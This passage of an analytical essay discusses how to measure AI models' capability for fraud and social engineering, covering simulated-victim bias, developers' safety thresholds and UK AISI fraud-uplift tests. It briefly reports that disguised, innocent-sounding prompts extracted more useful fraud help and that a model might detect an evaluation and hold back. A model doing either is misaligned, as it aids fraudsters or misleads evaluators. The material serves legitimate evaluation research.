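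A correction measured for one attacker can be wrong for another, even if the simulated target stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates the equivalent problem with a language model that graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B actually did 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader's true and false positive rates were 38 points apart for Qwen's answers and only 9 points apart for Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both, the Rogan-Gladen estimator put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. If a simulated target recognises one attacker's tricks more reliably than another's, using the same correction for both could likewise make the less dangerous attacker look more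 dangerous.

However, evaluators can reuse the human data when they change the target model. Fiedler notes that researchers can replace the grader without collecting new human labels, as long as they run the new grader on the old labelled examples. An evaluator could likewise keep emails that people have already received, along with the results, and send the same emails to each new simulated target. This works less well for conversations, because a new target gives different replies and the attacker then writes different messages. A new attacker model needs new human trials for any attack type, since nobody has yet received its messages.

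## What the bias means for capability thresholds

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it deceives people often enough to require further safeguards. If the threshold is a 20% deception rate and the rate measured on simulated targets is off by 15 percentage points, the bias alone may determine whether the model appears to cross it.

### Which frameworks cover deception

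Large AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares six developers' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Only Meta's and Microsoft's mention fraud or social engineering. Microsoft rates partial automation of low-level phishing as "Medium", the second of its four levels.

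Meta (2025) went further in its first framework, where one of the catastrophic outcomes it aimed to prevent was "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams". In the underlying scenario, a model runs a whole romance-baiting scam, from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than criminals charge for such services.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, expands this outcome to include extortion, and the scenario also names phishing and impersonation. Automating part of a scam can be enough if it makes fraud much cheaper or faster to run at scale. A model counts as high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and Meta then releases it only with safeguards that reduce the risk.

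Neither version gives a success rate. In 2025, Meta wrote that existing evaluations did not allow a fixed set of quantitative metrics. The second version does give a number for hacking, exempting a model from further cyber tests if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. For fraud, Meta plans to ask experts what holds scammers back, test whether the model removes those obstacles, and set a threshold for each. Spear phishing comes under a different outcome. Meta describes it as the ability to write personalised messages at massive scale "with a high success rate", but doesn't define "high".

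Google DeepMind added a level for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), it covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". This definition specifies no success rate either, and it covers fraud only if personal or company finances count as such a context. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still has a section on harmful manipulation.

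The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision and now relies on rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse to address it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even among the risks OpenAI was researching for possible inclusion. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

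Regulation brought the subject back in OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote it to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and it publicly summarizes how OpenAI assesses systemic risks under the Code. Because each developer writes its own framework, the level of manipulation that triggers safeguards can differ between companies. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming, which might or might not restore persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 revision.

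So an evaluator who finds that a model deceives 30% of simulated targets can't use Meta's or DeepMind's definitions to determine whether that is too many. Any numbers in these documents tend to describe harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Fraud fits this definition badly because its losses usually come from thousands of separate victims.

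### From success rate to expected harm

A success rate is only one of three numbers that determine how much damage a fraud does:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites UK data in which fraudsters posing as chief executives take more than £10,000 per case on average. The other figures in this table are invented.

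| Campaign | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | £50 | £500,000 |
| Fake orders from a chief executive | 500 | 10% | £10,000 | £500,000 |
| The same fake orders, automated | 5,000 | 10% | £10,000 | £5,000,000 |

The first two campaigns do equal damage, although one succeeds twenty times as often as the other. A 5% threshold for every attack type would flag the fake orders but not the phishing.

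In the third row, a model has taken over the correspondence and the gang can approach ten times as many companies. The expected loss is ten times higher but the success rate is unchanged, so a test that measured only the success rate would miss the increase. This is a realistic worry for relationship-based fraud because labour is a major cost.

Dividing a limit on harm by the number of attempts and the loss per successful attack gives a limit on the success rate. If society would tolerate £1 million of damage per campaign, the highest acceptable success rate would be 1% for the phishing, 20% for the fake orders and 2% for the automated ones. Thresholds should therefore differ between attack types even if simulated targets behaved exactly like people.

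The formula also makes small errors in the simulation matter more for attacks that rarely succeed. If a simulated target underrates both attacks by half a percentage point, it puts the success rate of the phishing at 0% and that of the fake orders at 9.5%. The estimated loss from the phishing falls from £500,000 to nothing, while that from the fake orders falls by only 5%.

The harm a developer adds is the difference between the harm with its model and the harm without it. Criminals already send millions of phishing emails, and in the field study by Czybik and colleagues, a generic email written by a model did no better than one written by hand. A model could have a respectable success rate at mass phishing and still add little harm, unless it also made the emails cheaper to send or reached more valuable victims.

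A serious practical objection is that evaluators can measure a success rate in a test, but they have to forecast attempts and losses, which depend on what criminals and banks do next. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), risk estimates for advanced AI are still mostly qualitative, and the numbers that exist often come from expert opinion. Even so, an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten may be useful. The Forum puts the economic damage that such frameworks are meant to prevent in the tens of billions of dollars. Mai and colleagues put the annual cost of romance fraud in the UK at £106 million, so doubling every success rate would still leave it far below that scale. Reported US losses from romance baiting are already over $4 billion and would need to grow only about fivefold to reach $20 billion.

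### Moving the threshold, correcting the score or testing people

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 20% on how often some attack may succeed against people. It then has to decide how to use a score from a simulated target it knows is biased.

A developer could adjust the threshold for each attack type. If the simulated target underrates fake payment orders by one unit of log-odds, a 20% limit for people becomes 8.4% in the simulation. If it overrates a direct request by the same amount, the limit becomes about 40%. The best argument for this approach is that the developer can publish these limits before testing the model. Anyone with the same simulated target can then rerun the test and compare the result with the published limit, and the developer can't choose a favourable correction after seeing the score.

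Another option is to keep the threshold at 20% and correct the score. A simulated rate of 10% for the fake orders would become about 23%, which is over the limit. Supporters of this option can point out that the threshold reflects a judgement about how much harm to people is acceptable, which shouldn't change because an evaluator has replaced GPT-4o with a newer simulated victim. A corrected score can also be reported with a confidence interval, whereas a limit of 8.4% looks exact even if it is based on 34 volunteers.

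The two options always give the same verdict when they use the same human data and the same correction. Under one, the result is 10% against a limit of 8.4%, and under the other it is 23% against a limit of 20%, so both are over the limit. The options differ in what outsiders can see and in when the developer commits itself. A developer could get most of the advantages of both by keeping one limit for people and publishing its correction method before it runs the test.

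Both options also share a weakness, since a correction fitted on one attacker model can be wrong for the next. A third position is therefore that evaluators should use simulated targets only to rank models and make absolute claims only after studies of people. If evaluating a new attacker requires human data anyway, the simulated score adds little to the final estimate. Human studies are also feasible for some attacks. In research on manipulation, Google DeepMind randomly assigned participants to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or a comparison without AI, then checked their attitudes and behaviour. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers.

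A ranking can sometimes support an absolute claim too. Suppose an older model scored 12% in human tests, and a new model does clearly worse against the same simulated target. If that ranking is correct, the new model would score below 12% in human tests and doesn't need one of its own. Meta already compares each new model with a reference class of similar models, so it could choose a reference model that already has human test results. The inference is reliable only when the gap between the models is large, because simulated tests often misrank nearly equal agents.

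The third position is weakest on relationship-based fraud, which causes some of the largest losses. Researchers can't take volunteers' savings, so the rule, applied strictly, would forbid any absolute claim about this attack, even though a developer would still have to decide whether to release the model.

The third position is still the strongest at present for exact figures, since nobody has shown that a corrected simulated rate matches the human rate for a new attacker. But sometimes a threshold decision requires only knowing which side of the threshold the true rate is on, and for that an evaluator may need to know only the direction of the bias.

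### What a score above or below the threshold shows

The bias can go in either direction, and the score can fall on either side of the threshold, which gives four cases.

| Direction of the bias | Score below the threshold | Score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated target overrates the attack | Reassuring: the human rate is lower still | Inconclusive: test the attack on people |
| The simulated target underrates the attack | Shows little: the human rate could be on either side | Alarming: the human rate is higher still |

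Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate on people. If the simulated target is too compliant, the attack works on fewer people than the score suggests. A score of 12% then puts the human rate below the threshold, but with a score of 35% the human rate could be on either side, for example 5% or 30%. If the target is too suspicious, the human rate is higher than the score, so a score of 35% puts it above the threshold, while with a score of 12% it could be on either side. Scores also vary by chance, so the evaluator should compare the threshold with the whole confidence interval. For a score of 12% in 250 runs, the interval is about 8% to 17%, which is still below 20%.

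The table holds only where human data have established the direction of the bias for the same simulated target, prompt, measure of success and group of people. In the forum study, changing the role in the prompt was enough to reverse Gemini's bias. When the direction is unknown, all four cells are inconclusive.

The reassuring cell also assumes that the attacker model tried its best. Meta acknowledges that a model may notice it is being evaluated and change its output. A simulated victim that answers every message in full sentences might well reveal the test. If the model then held back, it would score low even against a very compliant target. A new attacker may also use a trick that works on people but not on models, which would break the pattern seen with earlier attackers.

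An evaluator can sometimes narrow the range by using two targets, one known to be too compliant and one known to be too suspicious. The human rate then lies between their scores, so if both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the human rate does too. But the range may be too wide to help, as it would have been with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the emails Heiding and colleagues sent.

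An evaluator who can use only one simulated target should choose it based on which mistake is worse. An overly compliant target causes false alarms, each of which leads to an unnecessary human study. An overly suspicious target can cause a dangerous model to pass. Meta describes its first round of tests as sensitive detectors meant to confirm the absence of risk, with more realistic tests to follow if a model does too well. A simulated target in that first round should therefore lean towards compliance. It still has to refuse weak attacks, because a target that gave in to every attack would send every model on to a human study.

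Even an unbiased simulated target can give false reassurance about mass phishing, because a few hundred runs may contain no successes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence, since a single evaluation will rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. For social engineering, some of that evidence can come from tests without a victim.

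### Grading the help a model gives to a fraudster

The fraud tests that Mai and colleagues ran at the UK's AI Security Institute have no target, so they avoid the bias of simulated targets.

The researchers wrote tests for romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft, with versions of each for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. Each test has 12 fixed prompts, two for each stage of the crime: planning, researching the target, forging identities, engaging the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up. One version of the prompts states the criminal purpose openly, and the other disguises it as something innocent, such as research for a security talk.

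GPT-4.1 then graded each answer from 1 to 6 on actionability and on information access. Actionability measures whether a fraudster could use the answer directly. A refusal gets 1, generic information gets 2, ready-to-use material gets 4, and a tool that carries out the task almost by itself gets 6. Information access measures how far the answer goes beyond what a web search would provide.

Most answers were of little use to a fraudster. For actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. For information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Innocent-sounding prompts raised the average grade by 0.86 for actionability and 1.20 for information access, while simple jailbreaks in the system prompt made no detectable difference. Two "uncensored" models, whose makers had retrained them to remove their safeguards, produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of their answers.

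UK AISI concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk of misuse. That fairly describes what a fraudster would have got from these models, but the grades reflect both a model's ability and its willingness to help. With innocent-sounding prompts, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest average grade for actionability (3.26), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest (1.45). Both uncensored models were small, so the results can't show how much help a leading model would give without its safeguards. Capability thresholds usually concern that kind of help, and Meta typically assesses its models before adding safeguards.

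The institute also writes that the high-scoring answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's numbers make this doubtful. The design implies 31 model configurations, counting different reasoning settings separately, and only two of these were uncensored models. If each configuration ran equally often, those two produced about a quarter of the answers that scored 4 or higher for actionability, and the rest came from models that nobody had deliberately uncensored. Some of those models may have had weak safeguards to begin with.

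Mai and colleagues list several other limits. They tested only text and only low-effort jailbreaks. The prompts didn't change in response to the model's answers, whereas a real fraudster would follow up on whatever looked promising. For information access, nobody ran web searches, so experts had to judge from experience what a search would find. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on actionability less closely than the experts agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their low grades are weak evidence about current models.

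This kind of test mainly helps estimate the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm. A model that forges profiles and plans the messages lets a gang run more scams, even if each scam works no better. Meta's plan to look for the obstacles that hold scammers back calls for similar tests. To estimate the number of attempts from the results, evaluators would also have to measure how much time or money each answer saves a fraudster, which the institute's grades do not capture.
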